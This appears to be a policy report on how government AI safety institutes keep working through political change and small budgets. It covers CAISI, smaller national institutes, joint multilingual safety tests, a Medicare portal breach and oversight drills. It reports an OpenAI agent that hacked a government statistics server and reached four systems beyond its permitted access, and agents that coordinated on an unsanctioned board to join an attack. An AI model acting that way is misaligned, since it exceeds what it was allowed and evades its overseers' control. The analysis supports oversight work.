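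One of those parts may matter as much for continuity as CAISI's legal status. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a 23 July bill proposing audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. If Congress made these compulsory, a new president could not cancel the requirement on the first day in office, as Trump did with the one Biden imposed.

All of these bills will lapse unless the present Congress passes them before it ends on 3 January 2027. The committee vote on H.R. 9363 would not carry over, so the bill's supporters would have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. The idea has support from both parties, which gives the new Congress a reason to take it up, but the same was true after the committee vote in 2024.

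### Career posts, money and record-keeping rules

Career posts would protect CAISI's testers better than they protect its directors. Employees who complete their probation can appeal against dismissal, which makes a purge slower and more expensive. To use this protection, an institute has to recruit early in a presidential term or borrow experienced officials, who may already have it, from other agencies. H.R. 9363 would let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the normal rules on appointments and pay, but would not give them special protection against dismissal.

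The recent history of the Bureau of Labor Statistics suggests that a fixed term would not be enough to protect CAISI's director from dismissal. The bureau's commissioner serves a four-year term under federal law, but Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer in August 2025, well before hers ended, after the bureau published weak employment figures. A fixed term would still have some value, because cutting it short would attract attention that quietly withdrawing an appointment does not. A rule making a senior career official the automatic stand-in would do more to keep the centre working.

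Multi-year funding has worked better. The Technology Modernization Fund's two-year loan helped to pay for the centre before and after the election, but it ran out. The multi-year sums in the bills are only authorisations, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

Record-keeping rules cost the least and restrict a new government the least. Existing law requires agencies to keep documents but cannot make them write useful ones. CAISI could require staff to file a note within two days of every briefing to the White House, and have each outgoing director sign a list of current disclosures for the next one. Burns, who had four days, and Fall, who had three months, would both have needed such a list when they arrived.

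### When a new government should be free to change course

There is a serious democratic objection to protecting an institute from politicians. Voters elected a president who had promised to repeal Biden's order, and he did. If officials could continue Biden's programme anyway, the election would not have changed policy in this area. An institute that no politician can redirect might also keep testing for outdated dangers.

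Supporters of entrenchment also tend to want to entrench their own priorities. The America First Policy Institute wants a statute that guards CAISI's mission "against political turnover" and bars diversity work that a future administration might introduce. A Democratic think tank could use the same argument to call for mandatory bias tests. If each party wrote its current preferences into law, the centre would have a long list of duties and prohibitions and less freedom to respond to new models.

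The objection is convincing about the centre's mission but much less so about its findings, files and promises. A government that cares only about Chinese competition still benefits from knowing what an American model could do two years ago. It also needs developers to believe that promises of confidentiality will outlast the officials who make them. CAISI's work has some support within the president's own party. The Republican senator Ted Budd argued in a letter that more high-quality research by the centre's experts would strengthen American developers (Budd, 2026). He copied the letter to Lutnick and the White House chief of staff.

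The new reporting arrangement falls between these two categories. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both views could be right. CAISI had little influence in June 2026, and reporting directly to the White House could give its testers more.

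The informality is harder to defend than the access. An elected government is entitled to set the centre's priorities and overrule its advice. If it does so in writing, the next director can find the instruction and decide whether to keep it. But if an adviser persuades a tester over the phone to drop a finding, the next administration cannot tell from the file that anything is missing.

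## What smaller national institutes can do with limited technical staff

If the official in the two-week case works in Canberra, Seoul or Berlin, the developer may not warn her at all. Most frontier developers are American, and their closest testing relationships are with CAISI and UK AISI. Other governments also have hospitals and power grids that a dangerous model could attack, but most have far fewer people who could examine such a model.

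### Eight institutes compared

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to support the creation of AI safety institutes. They included every country in the table except India. "Not confirmed" means a budget or agreement may exist.

| Country | Institute began | Host and legal basis | Announced money | Agreement with a frontier developer | Took part in joint tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
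| Japan | February 2024 | A government IT agency; government decision | Not confirmed | Anthropic, October 2025 | Yes |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University; government decision | S$50 million for the host centre, from 2022 | Not confirmed | Yes |
| South Korea | November 2024 | A state research institute; named in the AI Basic Act | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Yes |
| Canada | November 2024 | The industry department; government decision | C$50 million over five years | Not confirmed | Yes |
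| France | January 2025 | Four existing state bodies; no legal identity of its own | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Yes |
| India | January 2025 | A network of research institutions; government decision | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | No |
| Australia | Early 2026 | The industry department; government decision | A$29.9 million over four years | Yes, with several developers | Yes |
| Germany | June 2026 | Two existing agencies; decision of the National Security Council | Not settled | Not confirmed | No |

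The Australian figure comes from Dudley-Nicholson. *AI on a budget* reports that only A$3.5 million of it was for the first financial year. It puts UK AISI's budget at A$120 million a year, about 16 times Australia's annual average. Australia spends less than a sixth as much per resident as Britain does.

If each post costs A$300,000 a year with overheads and computing, Australia's average budget pays for about 25 people. If a full review takes 120 person-days, eight of them working only on reviews could cover about 13 models a year, compared with the 30 a year in the earlier estimate for CAISI.

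Australia's AI Safety Institute, however, cannot spend all its time on frontier models, because its *About us* page also commits it to monitoring harm to families and businesses and to advising regulators. The institute's head, Kate Conroy, plans to work on both everyday harms and frontier risks, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre that doubts the budget is enough. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published by Pearls and Irritations, the independent MP Kate Chaney says she wants to raise the budget to as much as A$100 million a year.

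### What Japanese and South Korean law can demand

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, requires companies to cooperate with the government's AI policies. It also directs the government to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and to respond with guidance and advice. The Act sets no penalties, so an official who wants a developer's test results can cite the duty to cooperate but cannot fine a company that refuses.

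South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires the developer of a very large AI system to assess and reduce its risks, set up a way to respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The computing threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, so the Korean duty covers fewer models. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country, so the ministry has someone to send its questions to.

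If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents, inspect the company's premises and order it to stop or correct the breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, or 0.004 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million. A developer that doesn't submit its risk results can be fined only if it also disobeys an order, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A foreign developer that wants to keep selling in South Korea may comply anyway, because a public dispute with the ministry would probably cost it more than the fine.

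The AI Basic Act gives South Korea's AI safety institute a legal basis but leaves the powers with the ministry. This arrangement could suit a small country. The institute's testers can work with developers informally, and the ministry can demand whatever they cannot get by asking. But the ministry needs grounds to suspect a breach before it investigates, and the testers will often have to supply them. Developers may then become as cautious with the institute as they are with the ministry.

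### Singapore and the joint tests

Singapore's institute has no power to demand anything. It has concentrated on how models perform across languages and cultures, where a small Asian country has an advantage because many developers test their safeguards mainly in English. In late 2024 Singapore's media regulator and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence recruited people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models. Singapore then led a larger exercise for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group formed in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU as members.

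The Network has run three joint tests. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and the tendency to invent facts not in a supplied text. Small differences in method changed the scores, as did the techniques that let a large model run on cheaper hardware. Two institutes can therefore get different results from nominally the same model without either making a mistake.

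Singapore led the second test, in early 2025. Nine participants, including Japan, South Korea, Kenya and the EU, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, among them Malay, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. An AI model judged the answers, and people checked its judgements. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI judge's reliability also varied, which makes the differences in safeguards harder to interpret.

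An unreliable judge can distort comparisons between languages. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 per cent of prompts in both English and Telugu. In English the judge catches 95 per cent of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones, so the measured harmful rate is 11.3 per cent. In Telugu it catches only 60 per cent and wrongly flags 10 per cent, so the measured rate is 15 per cent. The measured rate is about a third higher in Telugu, although the true rate is the same in both languages.

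The third test covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led on hacking. The participants used tasks from public test sets and chose to study their testing methods rather than compare the models. This was reasonable for such a new kind of test, but it left officials with little to tell a minister about any particular model.

An official in Seoul who reads that a safeguard stopped 90 per cent of attacks in tests in London can't assume it would work as well in Korean. She also can't compare that figure with her own institute's result unless both tests used the same prompts, settings and judge. Institutes could start by running a small shared set of prompts alongside their own tests. With 100 prompts, two scores near 90 per cent would have to differ by about eight percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so the shared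 set would reveal only large differences.

The joint tests have helped improve testing methods, but they used public tasks and mostly models that anyone can download. They do not show that the members could share a developer's confidential information.

### Germany's institute inside two regulators

Germany has started its AI institute with staff it already employs. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a "nucleus" at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which regulates cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which enforces much of the EU AI Act in Germany. The National Security Council approved the institute on 8 June 2026, and by early August the nucleus was reportedly at work and talking to its French and British counterparts. A new agency would have had to recruit staff first, which would probably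 have taken longer.

The government insists that the institute will not regulate anyone, but developers may not be reassured while it shares offices with two bodies that do. As Pralle and colleagues point out, a company could fear that the BNetzA would take something it had told the institute voluntarily and ask the European Commission to use its enforcement powers. They suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two regulators, and nothing about a particular developer.

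That would protect developers but could leave Germany poorly defended. If the institute learned that a model could break into software used in German hospitals, the BSI would need to know which model and which software. A better rule might let the BSI use the information to defend networks but forbid both regulators from using it in a case against the company.

Pay is another obstacle, because federally funded bodies in Germany normally can't pay their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Pralle and colleagues favour setting up the institute as a state-owned limited company, like Germany's agency for disruptive innovation. A special law lets that agency pay more when it has compelling reasons, and carry 30 per cent of its annual federal funding into later years. Being a limited company does not confer these freedoms, so parliament would have to grant them to the institute too.

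Proposals for the budget of Germany's AI security institute range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, close to UK AISI's. With that much money, the institute would no longer be small. Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the government has yet to settle many of the questions that will determine what the institute can do.

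### Five ways to use a small staff

A country without €60 million has to choose what its few experts will do. The costs in the table are illustrative and assume $250,000 a year for each post, including overheads.

| Approach | Cost a year | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Specialise in one language or risk area | $1.5 million for six people | The danger lies in another area |
| Rely on another country's tests | $0.5 million for two people | The partner withholds its results or tested something else |
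| Pool staff with four other countries | $1 million for four people in a team of 20 | Several members need the team in the same week, or a developer refuses some nationalities |
| Hire contractors | $2.2 million for four reviews and two people to judge them | The contractor also wants work from the developer |
| Keep a few experts to question others' findings | $1 million for four people | Nobody has to answer their questions |

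A small institute that specialises can trade its expertise for results in other areas. UK AISI can probably find more flaws in a model's hacking safeguards than Singapore's institute can, but it may have nobody who can judge an answer in Malay. A small institute should choose a subject that will still matter in five years, because retraining its whole staff of six takes longer than retraining two people out of 60.

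Relying on a partner's tests is the cheapest option, and it makes sense for well-studied risks. A model's ability to break into a simulated network does not depend on which government runs the simulation. But the partner can lose its own access to new models. For 17 days in September, the White House wanted new models kept from UK AISI. If a developer had released one during that time, a country that relied entirely on British tests would have had no results before the release.

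Pooling avoids much duplicated work. If each of the eight countries in the first table fully reviewed 30 models a year, they would need 18 reviewers each, or 144 in total. A shared team of 18 could do the same reviews. Some duplication is useful, since a second team might catch the first one's mistakes, but eight full sets of reviews would waste scarce experts. The main difficulty is deciding which country's emergency comes first, and the members should agree on that in advance.

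Contractors help most when the institute needs a skill only once or twice a year, such as testing a biological model. The table assumes $420,000 for each full review, twice what the same work would cost CAISI in staff time. Government staff still have to specify the test and be able to recognise a poor report.

Every other approach in the table depends on that kind of judgement, so a government with almost no money should probably start with the four questioners. In the two-week case, they could not break the safeguards themselves, but they could ask the developer how many attacks it tried, for how long and in which languages, and ask a partner whether it had tested the same version. They could also tell a minister that the safeguards described as "sufficient" had only been tested by English-speaking attackers. If the developer ignored them, they would need help from a ministry with powers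 like South Korea's, or from a partner with better access.

### Passing on another government's findings

A partner institute that wants to help may be unable to share what it knows. The first obstacle is often its agreement with the developer. If OpenAI gave UK AISI a model on condition that only British officials saw the results, the institute would need OpenAI's consent before sharing those results with South Korean officials.

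Classified findings carry a second restriction. Governments that exchange intelligence generally follow a rule called originator control, which bars the recipient from passing information on without permission from the government that supplied it. If an American agency shared a classified finding with UK AISI, and UK AISI used it in a report, the British would need American permission to send that part to Japan, even if they had written every word themselves.

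Confidentiality laws can also depend on what kind of body is asking. Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if an agreement protects it. Japan's and Singapore's institutes are not regulators, so the AI Office might have to send them a finding through another ministry. Germany's institute is inside the EU but will have no role in enforcing the Act, and it is not obvious that the AI Office could simply send it a Model Report.

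The partner also has to consider the recipient's freedom-of-information law. Most such laws protect information received from foreign governments to some extent, but a developer's lawyers would have to check each one. Export controls can also cut off foreign testers. The June ban on foreign nationals using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, read literally, covered a tester in Canberra.

Intelligence agencies have long shared reports in short versions that leave out secret sources and methods. An AI safety institute could similarly warn its partners that a named model's safeguards fail against a certain kind of attack, without explaining how to carry it out. The recipient can act on the warning but can't check it, so its minister has to trust the sender. The best time to get permission for these warnings is before a test, when the institute and the developer can agree on which partners may receive them.

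### The Medicare portal breach

Australia's AI safety institute had agreements with frontier developers, yet in 2026 the government learned of a serious incident from an email to a public inbox. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of messages that a minister released to parliament.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent found it could run its own commands on the server through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of the server's program files and retrieved both public and non-public statistics. The agent reached four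 government systems in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting.

OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later described the effect on privacy as minor. The documents show what took up the time before his office heard about the incident.

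| Period | Days | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 54 | Live monitoring by OpenAI, or detection by Services Australia |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 29 | A legal deadline |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 9 | A named contact and a rule for passing reports on |

OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. In early September, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles says Altman did not mention the breach.

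An email reporting a security flaw reached Services Australia's inbox for security tips from the public at 2.42 am on 10 September. The agency has a cybersecurity centre that works around the clock, but it checked that inbox only once a day and found the email almost 36 hours later. Staff began checking the claim after the weekend, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day. They did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, twelve days after the email arrived.

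### Whether more technical staff would have helped

More model testers would probably not have prevented the Australian healthcare breach. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Developers mostly give institutes models they plan to release, so even an institute ten times the size could not have tested this one unless OpenAI had offered it.

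With better tests, Australia might still have known that such behaviour was likely. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, quotes Rebecca Johnson, an evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, who wants testers to examine how agents complete a task as well as whether they complete it. An agent that gets the right medical statistics by hacking a server would pass a test that checked only its answer. But nobody would have known to check the Medicare portal from a general warning that agents sometimes do this.

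Ordinary cybersecurity would have helped more. A server that runs strangers' commands without a password is vulnerable to human hackers too. Before the breach became public, the Department of Home Affairs had told agencies to fix long-neglected security basics first, and that they did not need access to the most advanced models to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The breach supports that advice, at least for agencies that run public websites.

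A legal deadline could have shortened the second delay. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, it would have had to report it two weeks earlier under a 15-day limit like California's, and 26 days earlier under a 72-hour limit like New York's. However, the breach, like the Hugging Face break-in, might not have met either state's definition of an incident. No reporting deadline would have helped during the first 54 days, when OpenAI had apparently not yet noticed the breach.

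In the nine days after the email, the government failed more in organisation than in skill. Services Australia had people who could confirm the flaw, and the government's AI Safety Institute studies AI agents, but nobody connected the two for more than a week. Before anyone in government knew about the breach, Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* had argued that AI incidents do not fit neatly into the national crisis framework. This one did fit the framework's category for cyber incidents, which covers breaches of confidentiality, so a new category alone would not have been enough. Somebody reading the inbox had to recognise that a message from OpenAI about its own model was not a routine tip and forward it to the institute.

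More technical staff would have been most useful after that. The public reassurance about patients' records rested largely on OpenAI's review of its own agent. Three or four people who regularly read agents' logs could have asked OpenAI for the full record of the run and compared it with the server's logs. If the two matched, the government would have had its own evidence for the reassurance. An institute as small as Australia's could do this if the agency keeps its logs for at least three months and OpenAI hands over the record.

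The government now plans to make such cooperation compulsory. It ordered a rapid review in September, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* covered reporting duties, escalation routes and the adequacy of existing law. Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that a new regulator will require frontier companies to allow independent evaluation, notify the government rapidly of incidents, and maintain security controls at every stage of development. The last requirement could cover internal models like the one that entered the Medicare portal, which EU rules may not cover because they exempt testing. But the legislation is not due until 2027, and Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June breach would have broken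 the planned law.

Two of the recommendations may work against each other. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes one under which the government would explore protection for developers who disclose incidents and near misses, similar to existing rules that limit how officials can use companies' reports of cyberattacks. Under another, it would consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. A company that feared prosecution would have a strong reason to delay its first report until its lawyers had finished investigating. Parliament could reduce the risk of delay by protecting a prompt first report from use in court, while leaving prosecutors free to gather other evidence.

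## Checking whether secret disclosures were used

In the two-week case, officials may have spent the time testing the model and warning hospitals, or nobody may have opened the company's message. If the public never hears about the case and no attack follows, outsiders cannot tell which happened.

A negligent office can keep a clean record for a long time by luck. Suppose it ignores five serious warnings in a year, and each has a 10 per cent chance of leading to harm that the public can trace to the model. The chance that none of them does is 59 per cent (0.9⁵).

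### The halt to CAISI's public reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed his executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The pause came amid concern that criminals could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did, so rivalry between agencies may also have played a part.

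Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director. Budd accepted that the NSA should have a large role and asked the two officials only to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's findings, and that its reports on DeepSeek help businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

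The halt did not cover everything. CAISI released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, more than five weeks after the reported order. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model, followed later that month.

Both reports also gave results for American models. CAISI tested how well models could turn known software flaws into working attacks, and scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent, GPT-5.5 at 41 and Claude Mythos Preview at 57, with some of the American models' safeguards switched off. Leading American models in the Kimi K3 report achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 20 of 41 tasks, and the two Chinese models in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The order may therefore have stopped only reports devoted to American models, but nobody has published its wording.

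CAISI's reports on Chinese models may have become narrower too. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship. The White House had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study both and publish "as appropriate". CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 covers general ability, hacking, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, but not political content.

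CAISI seems to have published little or nothing about models since July. On 8 November ABC News still said the centre had stopped publishing its research, and later that month the only news item on the centre's NIST page was the GLM-5.2 assessment. The reported reason for the pause was that agencies were implementing the order. The agencies completed the order's testing framework by August, so that reason is now much weaker.

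### The unpublished framework

The administration has not published the framework either, although it is not classified. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes a White House official who told Axios that this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The nonprofit had asked four agencies for the text, the list of participants and the legal basis, and it sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act.

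The two sides reached an agreement that month. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot properly oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that courts cannot review an action they cannot identify. This practical argument is sound, although as a litigant Protect Democracy has an interest in making the secrecy seem sinister. In Lawfare, Conner (2026) also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the White House was following the framework in September when it asked companies to keep new models from UK AISI.

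### Whether the secrecy is justified

There are good security reasons for withholding some results. A list of a model's weaknesses would help attackers whether the developer or the government wrote it, and a developer could train a model to pass a published test.

These reasons apply less well to what the administration has withheld. NIST describes CAISI's job as leading "unclassified evaluations", so classification alone cannot explain why its results stay private. CAISI also published hacking scores for American models in July, so somebody in government evidently thought scores were safe to release. Some AI companies have already seen the framework, so keeping it secret mainly excludes legislators, smaller companies and the public. An attacker would also learn very little from the name of the official who reviews a model.

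OpenAI was more open about its own failure, publishing a 37-page technical report on 26 August, within about six weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another outside evaluator, published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. A government could show how many warnings its experts had read while revealing far less than this.

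Secrecy is easiest to defend for classified tests and for flaws a developer has not yet fixed, but even in these cases an auditor with clearance can see the file.

### What each kind of oversight can detect

| Oversight | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Closed briefings to legislators | A decision that officials cannot explain | Whatever officials leave out |
| Inspectors general | Unread files and ignored findings | Technical errors, unless they hire experts |
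| National auditors | Weak procedures across several agencies | Recent failures, because audits are slow |
| Anonymised annual summaries | Trends, or a year with hardly any reviews | Careless reviews |
| Publication after a delay | Technical errors that outside experts can spot | Mistakes that officials needed to correct at once |

Briefings depend on whether legislators can insist on them. Khanna set a deadline of 1 September for answers, but he belonged to the minority party. In a letter about a different White House programme, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that they "lack the ability to compel" testimony. That should change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers and the committees that issue subpoenas.

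Legislators can also question the developer. In August the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing on its escaped models, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026). Legislators can find missing reports by comparing a company's list of what it sent with an agency's list of what it received.

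An inspector general can demand an agency's files. The Commerce Department has one that covers CAISI, but the Executive Office of the President does not have one. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior CAISI officials will move there and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

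The move might get test results to decision-makers faster. It would also put some of the evidence outside the Commerce inspector general's normal reach and place the three officials under a man who reportedly helped stop their centre's publications. Protect Democracy notes that freedom-of-information law covers both men's offices, so outsiders could still request records. Inspectors general also lack job security, since Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

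No published audit appears to cover how CAISI, UK AISI or the EU AI Office uses confidential disclosures. Britain's National Audit Office audits the accounts of UK AISI's parent department, and the European Court of Auditors can examine the Commission. But an auditor can confirm that an institute spent its budget lawfully without learning whether anyone read a particular risk report.

A useful audit could be small. Suppose an office receives 60 disclosures in a year and never reads six of them. An auditor who picks ten files at random has a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six, and one who picks 20 has a 92 per cent chance. The auditor should build the list of 60 from the developers' records as well as the office's, because a lost report would not appear in the office's records.

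California's annual summary under SB 53 has a similar weakness. It is meant to contain anonymised information about incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so it could omit reports that nobody reviewed. Cal OES could fix this by also publishing the number of reports it received. There are only a few large developers, so readers may still be able to guess which company an anonymised incident involved.

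Delayed publication lets outside experts check the technical work. A six-month delay would be a reasonable starting point for hacking scores, since UK AISI's tests suggest that downloadable models catch up with closed ones in about that time. Details of a flaw should stay private until the developer has fixed it.

### Five measures and how to game them

An office could report a few numbers every year without revealing any company's secrets.

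| Measure | How an office could game it | How an auditor could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Time from receipt to first expert reading | Open each file at once and read it later | Ask for the questions the reader wrote down |
| Share of claims checked | Check the easy ones | Choose the most important claims and count only those |
| Findings that reached a decision-maker | Put every finding in a weekly email | Ask the decision-maker what she learned |
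| Decisions changed | Claim credit for decisions already made | Compare the decision with a plan written before the tests |
| Staff who can reconstruct last year's files | Coach one person on one file | Choose both the person and the file |

Summary figures can hide the worst failures. If an office reads 50 simple disclosures within a day and leaves ten difficult ones for 40 days, its median reading time is at most one day, so it should publish the longest delay too. A risk report might contain 40 claims, of which ten matter for judging the danger. An office could report that it had checked 75 per cent of the claims without checking any of the ten that matter.

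Of the five measures, the number of decisions changed is the closest to what the public wants to know, but it is also the hardest to interpret. If testers confirm that a developer's safeguards work, the right decision may be to leave the release alone. An office that needed a high number might recommend pointless restrictions to reach it. Auditors should look for cases in which the findings clearly warranted a change and nobody made one.

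The last measure is a test that needs almost no technology. An auditor picks a file that an employee has never worked on and gives the employee two hours to explain what the developer disclosed, which claims the office checked, and why officials acted as they did. If eight of ten employees can do this, the office could probably keep using the disclosures after most of the people who first read them have left. CAISI would be a good place to start because its leadership has changed so many times.

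### A drill on a Friday afternoon

An office can run a drill with an invented disclosure and publish the timings, because an invented disclosure doesn't have to stay secret. This would give outsiders some direct evidence of how the office works.

In this drill, a former developer employee writes a three-page warning like the one in the two-week case. The writer deliberately leaves out the number of attempts behind each score and any test of the safeguards. Staff know a drill will happen during the year, but not when. An observer records the times and stops any message from reaching a real hospital or power company.

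| Time | What should happen | How a failure would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 4.40 pm | The warning arrives and the system phones the duty officer | Nobody opens it until 9 am on Monday |
| Friday, 5.15 pm | The duty officer marks it urgent and calls a hacking specialist | It joins the routine queue because it is so short |
| Friday, 6 pm | The specialist opens it on a secure device | A colleague emails it to her home account |
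| Friday, 7 pm | She lists what the company left out | Her list does not mention the safeguard tests |
| Friday, 8 pm | The office asks the company for full results and both versions of the model | Nobody can find the agreement or the company's emergency number |
| Saturday, 10 am | The official responsible for the decision hears of the warning and sets a date | An aide acknowledges it, and the official finds out on Tuesday |
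| Monday, noon | Testers report a way round the safeguards | They save it for a polished report on Friday |
| Tuesday, 4 pm | The official chooses a response and records the reasons | She asks for more tests without setting a deadline |
| Three months later | A colleague who took no part explains the case from the file | The file contains the decision but not the evidence |

If nobody opens the warning until Monday morning, the office loses just over 64 hours, or 19 per cent of its two weeks. The observer should note the failure, then hand the file to the duty officer so the office can still test the later stages.

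The observer gives the testers a sealed set of results on Monday morning, and they have to work out what matters and whom to tell. The drill can't include a full technical review, because that would take 12 people the whole fortnight. Without one, the drill might take 25 person-days, or about $44,000 at the staff costs used earlier for CAISI.

The decision on Tuesday will be the least realistic part of the exercise, because an official risks nothing by restricting an imaginary product. The observer can make the decision harder by having someone play the company's chief executive, who phones the official on Monday morning and insists that the model is safe. If the official promises, before the testers have reported, not to delay the release, the office has found a weakness that better testing would not fix.

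The file should show that phone call too. When the colleague reconstructs the case three months later, the observer can compare her account with the original log and see which events nobody wrote down.
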